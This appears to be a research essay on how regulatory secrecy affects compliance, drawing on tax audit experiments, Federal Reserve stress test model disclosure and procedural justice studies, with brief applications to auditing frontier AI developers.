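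Firms that received the audit figures paid 7.0% more VAT over the following year than firms that received the general letter. The effect halved in the second year and was no longer statistically significant. The size of the stated probability made no detectable difference, and firms that read of a 2% chance of an audit raised their payments about as much as firms that read of a 25% chance. The estimates are precise enough that ten extra percentage points of audit risk are unlikely to have raised payments by more than about 4%.

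Other high-risk firms learned that they had either a 25% or a 50% chance of an audit in the coming year. Payments did not differ significantly between these two groups either. This result is less conclusive than the main one, because the point estimate implies that firms with the 50% chance paid about 5% more.

In a survey nine months after the letters, firms that had received no information about audits put the chance of one at 40.7% on average, more than three times the true figure. Some may have answered "50%" because they had no idea, but the average was still 31.5% without those answers. Firms that had received the audit figures gave a lower average, 35.2%, yet paid more tax than the uninformed firms.

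Bergolo and colleagues suggest that the mention of audits frightened owners into paying, and that frightened people give little thought to probabilities. This explanation fits the results, although the survey is weaker evidence than the payment data because only about a quarter of the firms responded. Firms that had started paying more tax might also have had good reason to think an audit less likely.

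The experiment casts doubt on the usual argument for keeping audit rates secret. Uruguayan firms greatly overestimated their risk of being audited, so by the deterrence condition, telling them the true figures should have reduced tax revenue, but it did not. However, the firms received those figures in a certified letter signed by the head of the tax authority, which also served as a warning. Publishing the same figures on a website would inform firms without warning them as forcefully, and compliance might then fall.

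### What people learn from an audit

Firms can learn about a secret audit rate from being audited themselves. In Bergolo and colleagues' survey, among firms given no information about audits, those with a recent audit put their risk of a future one at 63.9%, compared with 38.1% for the others. Some of the gap may be justified, since the authority targets firms it suspects.

*Tax compliance after an audit* (Kasper and Rablen, 2023) studied this learning with 273 participants in Vienna. One group knew that the audit rate was always 10%. A second knew only that the rate was constant and between 5% and 15%. A third knew that the computer audited the 10% of participants who declared the least. In every round, participants estimated their risk of being audited and could earn money for accurate answers.

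| What participants knew | Change in perceived risk after an audit (percentage points) | Change in share of income declared (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is 10% | −4.3 | −13.2 |
| The rate is between 5% and 15% | −2.2 | −2.8 (not significant) |
| The lowest 10% of reports face an audit | −5.2 | +19.2 |

People who knew the audit rate acted as though being audited made another audit less likely, although it gave them no new information about their chances. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in craters because they believed that a second bomb would not land in the same place. People who were unsure of the rate made less of this mistake, probably because they also took an audit as a sign that the rate might be high.

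The fall in declared income is partly a statistical artefact, because someone who already declares everything cannot declare more after an audit. When Kasper and Rablen corrected for such limits, the −13.2 became +7.3 and the −2.8 became +13.8. The fall in perceived risk among people who knew the rate shrank to 2.6 points.

The largest improvement came from linking audits to behaviour. Participants whose low reports had triggered an audit concluded that others were declaring more than they had thought, and raised their own reports. They then correctly perceived less risk of another audit, because declaring more did make one less likely. But this kind of rule depends on the overseer's ability to compare firms fairly. *A competitive audit selection mechanism with incomplete information* (2025), another laboratory experiment, found that comparing taxpayers could reduce compliance when the authority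 lacked an unbiased measure of the differences between them.

### Why developers would soon know their chances

Frontier AI developers would probably learn their audit rate much faster than taxpayers do. Suppose a firm considers it equally likely that a tax authority audits 2% or 8% of firms each year. After three years without an audit, the odds in favour of the lower rate are only about 1.2 to 1, or (0.98 ÷ 0.92)³. Now suppose an overseer audits either 20% or 80% of a developer's major model releases. After audits of three releases in a row, the odds in favour of the higher rate are 64 to 1, or (0.8 ÷ 0.2)³. The taxpayer would need about 66 years without an audit to become equally sure.

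Developers could also share information about their audits. *Analyzing Institutional Uncertainty in the Context of a Simple Audit Scheme* (Meier, 2025) simulates taxpayers who try to work out a hidden audit threshold from what happens to people they know. Even when taxpayers share information this way, uncertainty can still reduce the average amount each person evades. But a handful of companies whose staff often know each other would have less to work out than a country's taxpayers.

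Relying on ambiguity is also riskier when there are few developers. A tax authority can accept that some people will treat an unknown audit rate as low, provided that more people treat it as high. With half a dozen developers, the only one that assumes a low rate could be the company whose safeguards matter most. The mention of an audit seems to have frightened the owners of small Uruguayan firms, but a large company with its own lawyers may not react the same way.

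An audit that requires internal documents and staff interviews cannot happen without the developer's knowledge, so uncertainty about what the auditor will examine should matter more than uncertainty about whether an audit will happen. A developer that has been through five audits can expect a sixth, but if the auditor makes a fresh selection of topics each time, the developer can infer little from earlier audits about which model, safeguard or incident will come up next. An auditor who keeps returning to the same three safeguards loses this advantage, because the developer can learn a pattern of topics as quickly as it learns an audit rate.

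An optimistic developer might still neglect a topic, assuming the auditor will not choose it. To prevent this, the overseer could publish a minimum chance of examination for every topic while keeping the random selection secret. Developers could then calculate the risk of neglecting a topic, and the overseer could set the minimum chance high enough to deter them.

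## Keeping the test itself secret: bank stress tests

An overseer can announce the date and subject of a test and still hide how it will calculate the result. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, did this for years with its stress tests of large banks. Banks knew they would be tested and saw the details of the hypothetical recession before their results came out, but they never saw all the formulas used to estimate their losses. The Federal Reserve published those formulas in October 2025, although one of its governors warned that banks would use them to game the test.

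### How an imaginary recession sets a capital requirement

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders would lose before its depositors lost any. A supervisory stress test estimates how much of that capital a severe recession would destroy. In February, the Federal Reserve (2026) announced the hypothetical recession for its 2026 test, in which unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%.

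The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes the 21 models that turn such a scenario into a result for each bank. Some project losses on loans or trading, and others project the income that would offset them. Together they project the bank's capital ratio (its capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets) over nine quarters. The models hold the bank's balance sheet constant, so a bank can't improve its result by planning to stop lending in a recession.

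Since 2020, the result has helped to set how much capital each bank must hold above the basic minimum. The formula for this "stress capital buffer" is

buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

with dividends also measured as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank starts with a ratio of 12%, falls to 9% in the imaginary recession and plans dividends worth 0.5%. Its buffer is 3.5%. If it has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, every percentage point off the projected fall frees $5 billion of capital, whether or not the bank has become any safer.

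Before October 2025, banks could see which variables mattered most in each model. From 2019, they could also see how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios. They did not have the full equations, so they could not calculate their own results in advance.

### Why secrecy can make banks too cautious

Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, defended this secrecy in a 2016 speech. He said that "full disclosure would permit firms to game the system" by taking risks in areas the test measured badly. Banks complained that even after their best preparation, they could unexpectedly fail the test, which would be costly. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) puts both concerns into one mathematical model.

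In the paper's model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough estimate from its own model. The bank always prefers the risky asset, because it does not bear the full cost to society if the asset loses value. The regulator wants the bank to hold the risky asset only if its crisis value is high enough. A bank with the safe asset always passes the test. A bank with the risky asset passes if the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark, which the bank knows. If the bank fails, it has to swap the risky asset for the safe one and also suffers a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

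If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank games the test by buying every risky asset that will pass, including those it knows would do terribly in a crisis. The bank knows more about the assets than the regulator does, but that knowledge no longer affects what it buys.

If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to gamble. It buys the risky asset only if

q × G ≥ (1 − q) × K

where q is its chance of passing, G is its gain from holding the asset and K is its cost of failing. Bad assets are less likely to pass, so the bank avoids the worst of them. The trouble is that it may also avoid a worthwhile asset that has a poor chance of passing.

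Suppose a bank can buy safe government bonds or make a batch of business loans. The loans are equally likely to be good, fair or bad, and only the bank knows which. The regulator can set a hard test or an easy one.

| Quality of the loans | Value to society | Chance of passing the hard test | Chance of passing the easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +10 | 80% | 95% |
| Fair | +4 | 40% | 70% |
| Bad | −12 | 10% | 30% |

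The bank gains 10 from any loans that pass and loses 10 if they fail, so under secrecy it lends only when its chance of passing is at least 50%. In the hard test, it makes only the good loans. In the easy test, it makes the good and fair loans and still avoids the bad ones. If the regulator publishes its model, the bank makes any loans that will pass. Adding up the expected value to society from one batch of each quality gives these totals:

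| | Hard test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Published model | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| Secret model | 8.0 | 12.3 |

Publishing is slightly better with the hard test, because secrecy deters the bank from making fair loans, but secrecy is much better with the easy test. Leitner and Williams prove that, in their model, a regulator that can choose the pass mark freely always does better by keeping its estimate secret than by revealing it. This is because secrecy prevents the worst gaming, and an easier test stops the bank from being too cautious.

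The best secret test still treats some banks harshly. In the example, the bank never makes bad loans under the easy test, so every batch that fails is good or fair. The regulator would prefer to pass these loans once the bank has made them, but if the bank expected that, it would make bad loans too. Some of the surprising failures that banks complain about may therefore be part of how a secret test works.

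### When a regulator should reveal part of the test

A regulator can also reveal part of its estimate. Suppose it has to use the hard test, perhaps because the law fixes the pass mark. It could warn the bank whenever the loans score so badly that they would fail even the easy test. If no warning comes, fair loans now have a 57% chance of passing, so the bank makes them. Bad loans have only a 33% chance, so the bank still avoids them. The total rises to 9.6, higher than under full secrecy or full disclosure with the same test.

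Partial disclosure can also help when the regulator can choose the pass mark but banks lose little by failing. Suppose a bank loses 3 instead of 10 if it fails. It will now lend if its chance of passing is at least 23%, so it makes even the bad loans under a secret easy test. A secret hard test deters those loans and gives a total of 9.6, but it fails many worthwhile loans.

Here the regulator could use the easy test and tell the bank when its loans score well enough to pass the hard one. A bank told this will lend regardless of loan quality. Without that message, a bank has only a 22% chance of passing with bad loans, so it avoids them but still makes good and fair ones. The total is 11.1, compared with 8.7 for the best published test. Leitner and Williams recommend some disclosure in cases like this, even when the regulator can set the pass mark freely.

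The same numbers show that publishing a model need not require a harder test. In his 2017 farewell speech, Tarullo suggested that the Federal Reserve would have to raise minimum capital requirements materially to offset gaming if it published its models. Leitner and Williams find this only partly correct. When failure costs the bank 3, publishing the test changes the better choice from the hard test to the easy one.

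Secrecy works worst when the same test must cover very different banks. Suppose one bank loses 1 by failing and another loses 200. Under a secret easy test, the first bank makes all its loans and the second makes none, for a total of 8.7. Publishing the model raises the total to 17.4, because the second bank then lends whenever it knows it will pass. An evaluator would have a similar problem with a held-out AI test if failing would harm one developer far more than another.

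Leitner and Williams's results depend on a simple pass-or-fail test of one asset. Since 2020, a bank that does badly has had to hold a larger capital buffer, so a small surprise hurts it less than an outright failure would, and banks may have less reason to be overly cautious. Real banks can also spread their money over many kinds of loan, which gives them more ways to exploit a published model.

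There is little evidence that secrecy makes banks overly cautious. Leitner and Williams cite a 2016 study by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino, which suggests that banks made fewer mortgages while they were unsure how regulators would treat them, but that uncertainty was about future rules rather than a hidden test. Leitner and Williams note that other studies of how stress tests affect lending do not examine the effect of regulatory uncertainty.

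### From a lawsuit to a published model

The Federal Reserve changed its policy under legal pressure, not because of new evidence about gaming or caution. On 23 December 2024, it announced that it would seek comment on its models, in a press release whose title cited the "evolving legal landscape". Industry groups representing banks such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs sued it that month for more transparency and a say in the rules, according to 鲍's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, later criticised her colleagues for acting only once a lawsuit had become inevitable.

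The Federal Reserve Board voted 6 to 1 for the proposal in October 2025, as GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reported. With it, the Fed published the models' equations, variables and coefficients, their known limitations and the alternatives it had considered. It also promised to seek comments on the imaginary recession every year, and on any material change to the models before using it. A change would be material if it could move one bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or all the banks' ratios by an average of at least 0.1 points.

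The proposal would also let the Federal Reserve privately give each bank more detail about its own results, which it refused to do in 2019.

In February 2026, the Board froze the banks' existing buffers until 2027. Bowman said this would give the Federal Reserve time to correct any model deficiencies that the public pointed out. Governor Michael Barr dissented, arguing in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (Barr, 2026) that requirements should reflect the banks' latest risks and that the freeze was an example of the stagnation he had predicted. A capital requirement can go out of date while an overseer consults on how to calculate it, though this delay came from a one-off reform and later consultations may be faster.

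The final rules of 30 September 2026 largely follow the 2025 proposals. According to TNOnline, they set the models for the 2027 test and confirm the annual invitation to comment. Banks with large trading businesses will face two sudden market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count. This should make gaming the test a little harder, since a bank that protects itself against one shock may still be exposed to the other. From 2028, the Federal Reserve will base each bank's buffer on the average of its two latest results, if the bank took part in both tests.

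### The case for publishing the models

*Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Bowman, 2025) lists three long-standing faults in the test: limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year, and no meaningful way to appeal. Bowman argues that banks cannot plan their capital properly if they cannot predict the requirement, and that the requirement may not match their actual risks.

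Her argument about accuracy seems the strongest. If a hidden model overestimates the losses on some kind of loan, banks may make too few of those loans for years, and nobody outside the Federal Reserve can identify the mistake. In a memo, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability of the Board’s stress testing framework* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), Federal Reserve staff expect comments from academics, analysts and banks to improve the models. They also expect publication to increase confidence that the tests are fair and to help investors judge how risky each bank is.

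The swings in capital requirements are a weaker reason to publish, because the regulator can reduce them by averaging results over two years, without disclosing anything. The change in a two-year average is half the difference between this year's result and the result two years ago. If results vary independently from year to year, averaging alone therefore halves the typical annual change. The Federal Reserve expects all its changes together to reduce volatility by about 50%, so averaging may account for most of the improvement.

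Banks could also have an appeals process without full publication of the models. A bank could challenge an error in its data, or ask independent experts with access to the secret models to review its result. But it would struggle to argue that a formula was wrong without seeing it, so the banks' complaint about appeals is strong on this point.

### The case for keeping them secret

*Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) gives ten reasons for opposing the proposal. Barr expects banks to move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. He also expects them to make their balance sheets look safer for the test, partly with temporary hedges they could not realistically maintain in a crisis. Unlike selling its riskiest loans, these tactics would improve a bank's result without making the bank correspondingly safer.

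Barr also disputes that public comments will make the models more accurate. He predicts a "one-way ratchet", in which banks object to the errors that raise their requirements and ignore those that lower them. Even if every objection were correct, fixing only the errors banks complain about would make the test too lenient. Academics and campaigners could point out errors in the other direction, but they have less money at stake and know less about the banks' loans.

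Barr also worries that the models will stop keeping up with new risks, because every important change will need a public consultation. The staff concede in their memo that publication could delay material changes while risks build up in areas that the test treats leniently. They also concede that banks might rely on the same model and so share its blind spots. Barr expects this to weaken the banks' own risk management and concentrate their money in the assets that the models favour.

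Since 2019, the Federal Reserve has shown how its models treat some hypothetical loan portfolios. Leitner and Williams suggest that even this limited disclosure could lead banks to crowd into portfolios like the published examples, because those portfolios' results would be easier to predict. Keeping everything else secret would not prevent this, and could make the examples more attractive.

Publication is also hard to undo. Barr points out that if the comments showed that disclosure did more harm than good, the Federal Reserve could not make the models secret again without materially changing them. He objects that the Board published the models before settling whether it should.

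Some of Barr's objections have little to do with disclosure, because they concern model changes that the Federal Reserve could have made in secret. He calculates that the proposed changes to three groups of models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 tests, equal to roughly $115 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve expected a new model of banks' income to offset most of this increase. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the new model relies on the industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, which would give banks a reason to game the test by submitting more optimistic estimates.

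After the final vote, Barr said that the Board risked relying on a test that could no longer properly assess whether the largest banks had enough capital. A bad test can be worse than no test if it reassures people who would otherwise be careful. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wants supervisors to stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, 鲍 reports. That would also give banks less reason to game it.

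Barr is more convincing on incentives and Bowman on correcting mistakes that hurt banks, but neither shows how large these effects are. According to Barr, the proposal includes an acknowledgment that gaming will increase but no estimate of how much this will reduce capital.

### What the 2027 results could show

Banks will receive their first results under the new rules from the 2027 test. The Federal Reserve normally publishes stress test results in June.

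The 2026 results are poor early evidence of gaming, even though the banks did unusually well. Capital across the 32 banks fell by only 1.6 percentage points in the hypothetical recession, the Federal Reserve (2026) announced in June. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that this was the smallest fall since the 2020 reform. The Federal Reserve attributes the improvement to higher interest income, which more than offset larger loan losses. Barr had also objected in February that changes to the models made the 2026 test less severe. The 2025 test is a better baseline because banks arranged their balance sheets for it before they could read the models.

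A good result in 2027 could come from safer banks, milder models or gaming. To tell these apart, the Federal Reserve could run its 2025 models on the banks' 2027 balance sheets. The difference between the old and new models' results would show how much of any improvement came from changing the models. The Federal Reserve could then compare the remaining improvement with measures that banks have less reason to manipulate, such as the prices investors pay for insurance against a bank's default. If the test results improved but these measures did not, gaming would be a likely explanation.

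Temporary changes around the test date would be easier to detect. Under the 2025 proposal, the main test uses balance sheets from 30 September, and the Federal Reserve publishes the draft recession around 15 October. That is too late for a bank to rearrange its loans for that year's recession, but it can still prepare for the published models. Supervisors could look for hedges that appear in late September and disappear in October, much as Zou compared air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days.

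They could also check whether banks' portfolios become more alike, and whether banks move money into assets for which the published models project lower losses than the banks' own stress tests do. The second check is possible because many of the largest banks already have to run their own tests. It would become less useful if those banks copied the Federal Reserve's models, as Barr fears, because the two sets of projections could then converge without any fall in risk.

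More risky lending would not prove that banks are gaming the test, because publication could increase it in two ways. Banks that secrecy had made too cautious might start making worthwhile loans they used to avoid, or, if Barr is right, banks might make loans that are riskier than the models suggest. The difference would appear only when borrowers came under pressure. Losses well above the models' projections for those conditions, concentrated in the kinds of loans that banks had expanded since October 2025, would support Barr. That evidence may take years to arrive, and there may be very little of it without a recession.

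## Unexplained decisions, suspicion and trust

Studies of inspection dates, audit rates and stress tests measure what firms do, but few examine whether firms think the overseer treats them fairly. That is the subject of research on procedural justice, meaning the perceived fairness of how an authority makes a decision, whether or not the decision is favourable. Tom Tyler, the theory's best-known advocate, argues that people who see fair procedures come to regard the authority as legitimate, or deserving of its power, and then obey it even when it is unlikely to catch them. If he is right, an overseer that hides its reasons could lose compliance where it cannot check.

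### The parts of a fair procedure

According to Tyler, people judge a procedure by six things: a chance to tell their side, consistency, impartiality, accurate and transparent decision-making, a way to correct mistakes, and respect (Rorie, Simpson and colleagues, *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, 2018). CPHLR's *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (2023), a guide to the theory for people working in public health law, sorts similar items into fair decision-making and fair personal treatment.

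An overseer that gives no reasons for its decisions affects some of these parts more than others.

| Part of a fair procedure | If the overseer gives no reasons |
|---|---|
| Being heard | The firm can still speak, but cannot tell whether anyone took notice |
| Consistency | The overseer may treat all firms alike, but none of them can check |
| Stated reasons | Gone |
| Respectful treatment | Unaffected, unless the firm takes silence as an insult |
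| A route of appeal | The firm can still appeal, but has to guess what to argue against |

An overseer that withholds its reasons may still listen carefully and treat every firm alike, but the firm has to trust that it does. Banks complained of this kind of problem with the Federal Reserve's secret models, which left them with a result they could not properly contest.

Hiding the date of a check interferes much less with the items on this list, since a restaurant can still dispute the report of a surprise inspection. If the theory is correct, unexplained decisions should cause more suspicion than unannounced visits.

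### Inspectors and nursing homes

In 1987, Australia's federal government began taking over nursing home inspections from the states and introduced 31 standards of care. A team spent an average of six and a half hours in each home, rated it on every standard and discussed the ratings with staff. The home then had six weeks to object to the final report.

In *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) used two rounds of these inspections, mostly 18 to 20 months apart, to test whether homes improved more when their directors thought the inspectors were fair. They describe this as the first quantitative test of the theory on companies rather than individuals. Inspectors visited 341 homes twice, but the main analysis covers only 192 because many homes had changed directors between visits and some directors did not reply.

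The overall fairness score, which ran from 0 to 10, did not significantly predict improvement. After controlling for the first inspection's result, each extra point was associated with 0.15 more standards met at the second (standard error 0.20). This is only weak evidence of no effect, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to +0.54. A home whose director rated the inspectors four points higher than another director did might have met about two more of the 31 standards, or about one fewer.

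Makkai and Braithwaite also tested six parts of procedural justice separately, and only one, which they call control, was significantly linked to improvement. They measured it by asking whether inspectors gave directors a chance to put their view, took notice of it and let it influence the ratings. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive among six at the usual 5% threshold is roughly one in four. But they had expected control to matter most, which makes the result more credible than one they hadn't predicted.

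Makkai and Braithwaite doubt that directors who argued well simply talked inspectors into better ratings, because independent inspectors who rated the same 50 homes reached very similar totals.

Fear of punishment predicted improvement no better than overall fairness did, but praise did predict it. Homes whose inspectors reported using praise one standard deviation more than average met about 1.5 more standards.

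Fairness was much more closely related to what directors thought of the inspections. The overall fairness score had a correlation of 0.54 with satisfaction with the programme, while the number of standards the home had just met had a correlation of only 0.15. Directors seem to have minded how inspectors treated them more than how well they scored, but this had no clear effect on the care their homes provided. The argument that opacity leads to gaming by causing suspicion depends on both links, and the link from suspicion to gaming looks weaker here.

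However, these inspections were unusually open. On average, directors agreed with 28.5 of their 31 ratings at the first inspection. Almost half had no opinion on whether they could get a mistake corrected, probably because hardly any had tried. Makkai and Braithwaite warn that consistency and appeals might matter more in industries that are less content with their inspectors.

An inspector in New Jersey gave one reason why appeals are rare. When a regulator bans a home from taking new residents, the home can get the ban lifted by fixing the problem, so it seldom appeals. If the home did not know what the problem was, it could not fix it and would have more reason to appeal.

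### Taxpayers, managers and farmers

Several surveys of individual taxpayers give the theory more support. Murphy, in *The role of trust in nurturing compliance*, surveyed 2,292 taxpayers accused of tax avoidance and concluded that threats and legal coercion can sometimes fail to gain compliance. Murphy, Bradford and Jackson later surveyed 359 tax offenders three times. They found that fairness was linked to compliance through offenders' identification with the community and their sense that the authority was legitimate, according to the abstract reproduced in the American Judges Association's *Procedural Fairness Works* (2015).

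Fair treatment may matter most to people who object to the rules. *Nurturing regulatory compliance* (Murphy, Tyler and Curtis, 2009) found, in surveys on taxation, social security and law enforcement, that procedural justice was more important for compliance among people who questioned the law's legitimacy than among those who accepted it. Unexplained decisions may therefore do more harm when an overseer is enforcing a new and disputed rule than when everybody accepts the rule.

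The results for company managers are much weaker. Rorie and colleagues asked environmental managers in the United States how likely they were to do what the manager in a short story did. In some stories the manager broke the law, for example by ignoring a regulator's order or releasing a toxic substance into a waterway, and in others he did more than the law required. Only 717 people took part, about 12% of those the researchers could reach.

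Procedural justice predicted very little. Managers who agreed that blameless people should be free from government intervention were less likely to say they would ignore a regulator's order. Those who thought regulators should let people defend themselves were more willing to tighten security at chemical stores beyond the legal minimum. But the fairness measures did not predict whether managers would release toxins, mislabel hazardous waste or cut pollution below the legal limit. With four measures of fairness and five stories, there were 20 possible links, so about one would be expected to be significant at the 5% level by chance.

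Rorie and colleagues conclude that fairness matters only when managers deal directly with regulators. This is plausible, since a manager is unlikely to resent an inspector she has never met. But the survey measured how much managers value fair procedures, not whether regulators had treated them fairly. A manager who values fairness highly might be especially angry about an unexplained fine. The weak results therefore don't rule out an effect of bad treatment.

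Opacity can also reduce compliance without making anyone suspicious. Winter and May (2001), in *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found that knowing the rules played a critical role in Danish farmers' compliance with them. A farmer who doesn't know how much manure she may spread could break the limit even if she trusts her inspector completely. An overseer creates the same problem when it hides its standard, or fails a firm without saying which part the firm breached. Winter and May also found that formal inspections helped up to a point, but coercion could backfire.

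*Regulatory enforcement and compliance* (May and Winter, 1999), an earlier study of Danish farm regulation, found that agencies' enforcement choices did more to bring about compliance than the styles of individual inspectors. Agencies usually decide whether firms receive written reasons, so this finding is a reason to study disclosure policies as well as inspectors' manners.

### When good behaviour earns good treatment

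Even a strong correlation between fair treatment and compliance would not prove that fairness causes compliance, because inspectors may be friendlier to firms that already comply.

Suppose that 50 of 100 firms are careful and meet a standard 90% of the time, while the other 50 are careless and meet it 50% of the time. Inspectors are warm towards 80% of the careful firms and 30% of the careless ones, but their manner has no effect on compliance. Of the 55 firms that get warm treatment, 79% will meet the standard, compared with 59% of the other 45. Researchers surveying these firms would find a gap of 20 percentage points and might attribute it to the inspectors' manner.

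*Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite, 1994) reports that inspectors of Australian nursing homes acted more distrustfully towards homes that were untrustworthy and at risk of providing poor care. The study also links trust to improved compliance, but this link is hard to interpret because inspectors adjusted their behaviour to the home.

Makkai and Braithwaite compared each home with its own earlier record by adjusting for its first inspection, so a home that had always been good could not create a false link merely by staying good. But directors answered the questions on control and most other parts of fairness after the second inspection, when they had already seen the new ratings. A director whose home had just improved might have remembered the inspectors as better listeners. The low correlation between ratings and satisfaction suggests that this bias was small but does not rule it out.

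Repeated surveys, like the three that Murphy, Bradford and Jackson gave to tax offenders, can show whether a feeling of fairness came before a change in behaviour, but they can't rule out that something else caused both. For example, someone who is becoming more settled in life might both complain less about the tax office and pay on time.

Random assignment deals with both problems. If an authority randomly chooses which firms get an explanation, careful and careless firms should be about equally common in each group, so a later difference in compliance is probably due to the explanation. Authorities rarely agree to do this, but Australia's tax office did.

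### A tax letter with reasons

For *A Letter from the Tax Office*, Wenzel (2006) worked with the tax office to send one of three letters, chosen at random, to each of 2,052 small business owners who had missed the deadline for a quarterly tax statement. The standard letter said that the statement was overdue and mentioned penalties. The second version also explained why the office collects tax, why it imposes penalties and why the letter could not be more specific. The third added sympathy instead, telling people that the office believed they were honest and knew that times could be difficult.

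About 45.8% of those who received the standard letter complied within four or five weeks, compared with 51.4% of those who received the sympathetic one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.043). The explanatory letter raised the odds of compliance by 22%, which implies a rate of about 51%, but this effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.074). When Wenzel combined the results for the two new letters, compliance was significantly higher than with the standard one (p = 0.028).

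An increase of five percentage points is useful to a tax office, which can reach thousands of people for little more than the cost of rewording a letter. The result is less useful as evidence about gaming, because the experiment measured whether people filed, and a builder who files promptly can still leave cash jobs off his return.

*Principles of procedural fairness in reminder letters*, a paper on a field experiment with the same three kinds of letter, calls the overall evidence "weak and inconsistent". This makes the benefit of explanations look less certain, whether the paper reports a separate trial or an earlier analysis of the same one.

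The tax office's explanations were also rather general. They described why penalties exist but did not give reasons for a decision about a particular person, as a regulator would if it explained why a firm had failed an audit.

Experiments by the psychologist Jerald Greenberg, which Wenzel reviews, come closer to testing the effect of explaining bad news. When a company had to cut pay temporarily at some of its plants, workers stole less and were less likely to leave where managers explained the cut in detail and respectfully. In a later laboratory experiment, Greenberg underpaid participants and varied the explanation and the respect separately. A fuller explanation and more respect each reduced how much participants tended to steal from the experimenter to make up the difference.

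Greenberg's study is the best evidence here that explaining a decision can reduce hidden misconduct. The stealing resembles gaming because people secretly took back what they thought the authority owed them. Some firms may react the same way. The head of a US nursing home association told Makkai and Braithwaite that an owner who thinks a fine is unfair will take the money from residents' food and blame the regulator. That is one person's opinion, though, and he represented the industry paying the fines. Greenberg's participants also had a clear loss to recover, unlike a firm that receives a pass without an explanation.

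### Power and trust on the slippery slope

In psychologists' slippery slope model of tax compliance, both fear and trust lead people to pay. People comply because they are forced to when they think the authority is able to detect and punish evasion, and they comply voluntarily when they trust it to act fairly and for the common good. When both the authority's perceived power and trust in it are low, people are likely to follow their own interests and evade tax.

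The two kinds of compliance can look identical in an overseer's records. Two factory owners may both have their filters running whenever the inspector arrives, one because he fears the fine and the other because he accepts the rule. The model predicts that only the first would switch his filters off if the inspector stopped coming.

The model helps explain why secrecy might have opposite effects. An overseer that hides its inspection dates gains power because firms can't tell when they are safe from inspection. If it also refuses to explain its decisions, it may lose their trust. Firms could then comply better with the rules it can check and worse with those it can't. Inspection results alone would show only the improvement.

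Psychologie Aktuell's *Trust and legitimate power improve the tax compliance* reports that both power and trust influence compliance, which supports the model. It also describes an experiment that distinguishes coercive power, which relies on force, from legitimate power, which people accept as rightful. About 160 people imagined receiving either a personal letter or a public brochure from a tax authority that used either coercive or legitimate power. Because the tax bill was imaginary, experiments like this are better at showing which authority people prefer than how much they would actually pay.

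The letters from Australia's tax office are a partial test of the model with real taxpayers. All three letters mentioned penalties, so the office's power stayed roughly constant while its manner changed, and compliance rose a little. The nursing home results fit the model less well, because neither the perceived threat of sanctions nor the overall fairness score predicted improvement, though that score measures fairness rather than trust.

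Power and trust may also affect each other. The Danish finding that coercion can backfire and Murphy's conclusion that threats can fail suggest that an authority can lose trust by using its power harshly, though some uses of power may not have this effect.

### Publishing reasons or publishing every discussion

An overseer can explain a decision without publishing every draft report, staff email and argument between colleagues that led to it. To give its reasons, the overseer tells the firm which requirement it failed, what evidence the overseer relied on and why the firm's objections did not change the result.

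The studies above mainly support giving firms reasons and a hearing. Nursing home directors could discuss their ratings with the inspectors before the final report, and the tax office explained its decisions in a letter. Neither agency had to publish its staff's private discussions. Most of the parts in the table above depend on what the overseer tells the firm about its own case, so a good written decision could supply them.

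Publishing deliberations would mainly help with impartiality. A regulator can give a sensible reason for failing a firm when the real reason was pressure from a competitor, and its emails might reveal this. But staff who expect strangers to read their emails may stop writing down their doubts, which would make the decision worse and the record less informative. Drafts can also reveal the content of a test the regulator wants to reuse.

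One compromise is to let an independent reviewer read the deliberations and confirm that the published reasons are the real ones. Another is to publish dissents. The Federal Reserve Board does this when its governors disagree, so banks and the public can read Michael Barr's objections to the new stress test rules without reading every staff discussion. A published dissent might reduce confidence in a decision, but it also shows that somebody made the opposing argument before the vote.

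### Reading disrespect into silence

Wenzel's preliminary study shows how people judge an authority that doesn't explain itself. He asked 199 economics students to imagine that they owned a small business and had received one of the three letters. They then rated it on a seven-point scale.

| Letter | Openness about reasons | Respect and concern | Overall fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.00 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
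| Explanatory | 4.79 | 4.31 | 4.54 |
| Sympathetic | 4.90 | 5.02 | 4.65 |

Students found the explanatory letter more respectful than the standard one, although it expressed no more sympathy. They seem to have found the standard letter's lack of explanation somewhat disrespectful. This supports the view that opacity towards the firm matters because it lets people imagine unfair treatment.

The sympathetic letter also supports this view. It contained fewer explanations than the explanatory letter, but students rated it just as highly for openness, and it worked at least as well with real taxpayers. If missing information were the whole problem, kind words should not have worked as well as explanations.

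Length could explain part of the difference, since both new letters were longer and students may have appreciated the effort. But students also valued brevity and rated the standard letter the most concise. The two new letters still scored higher on overall fairness.

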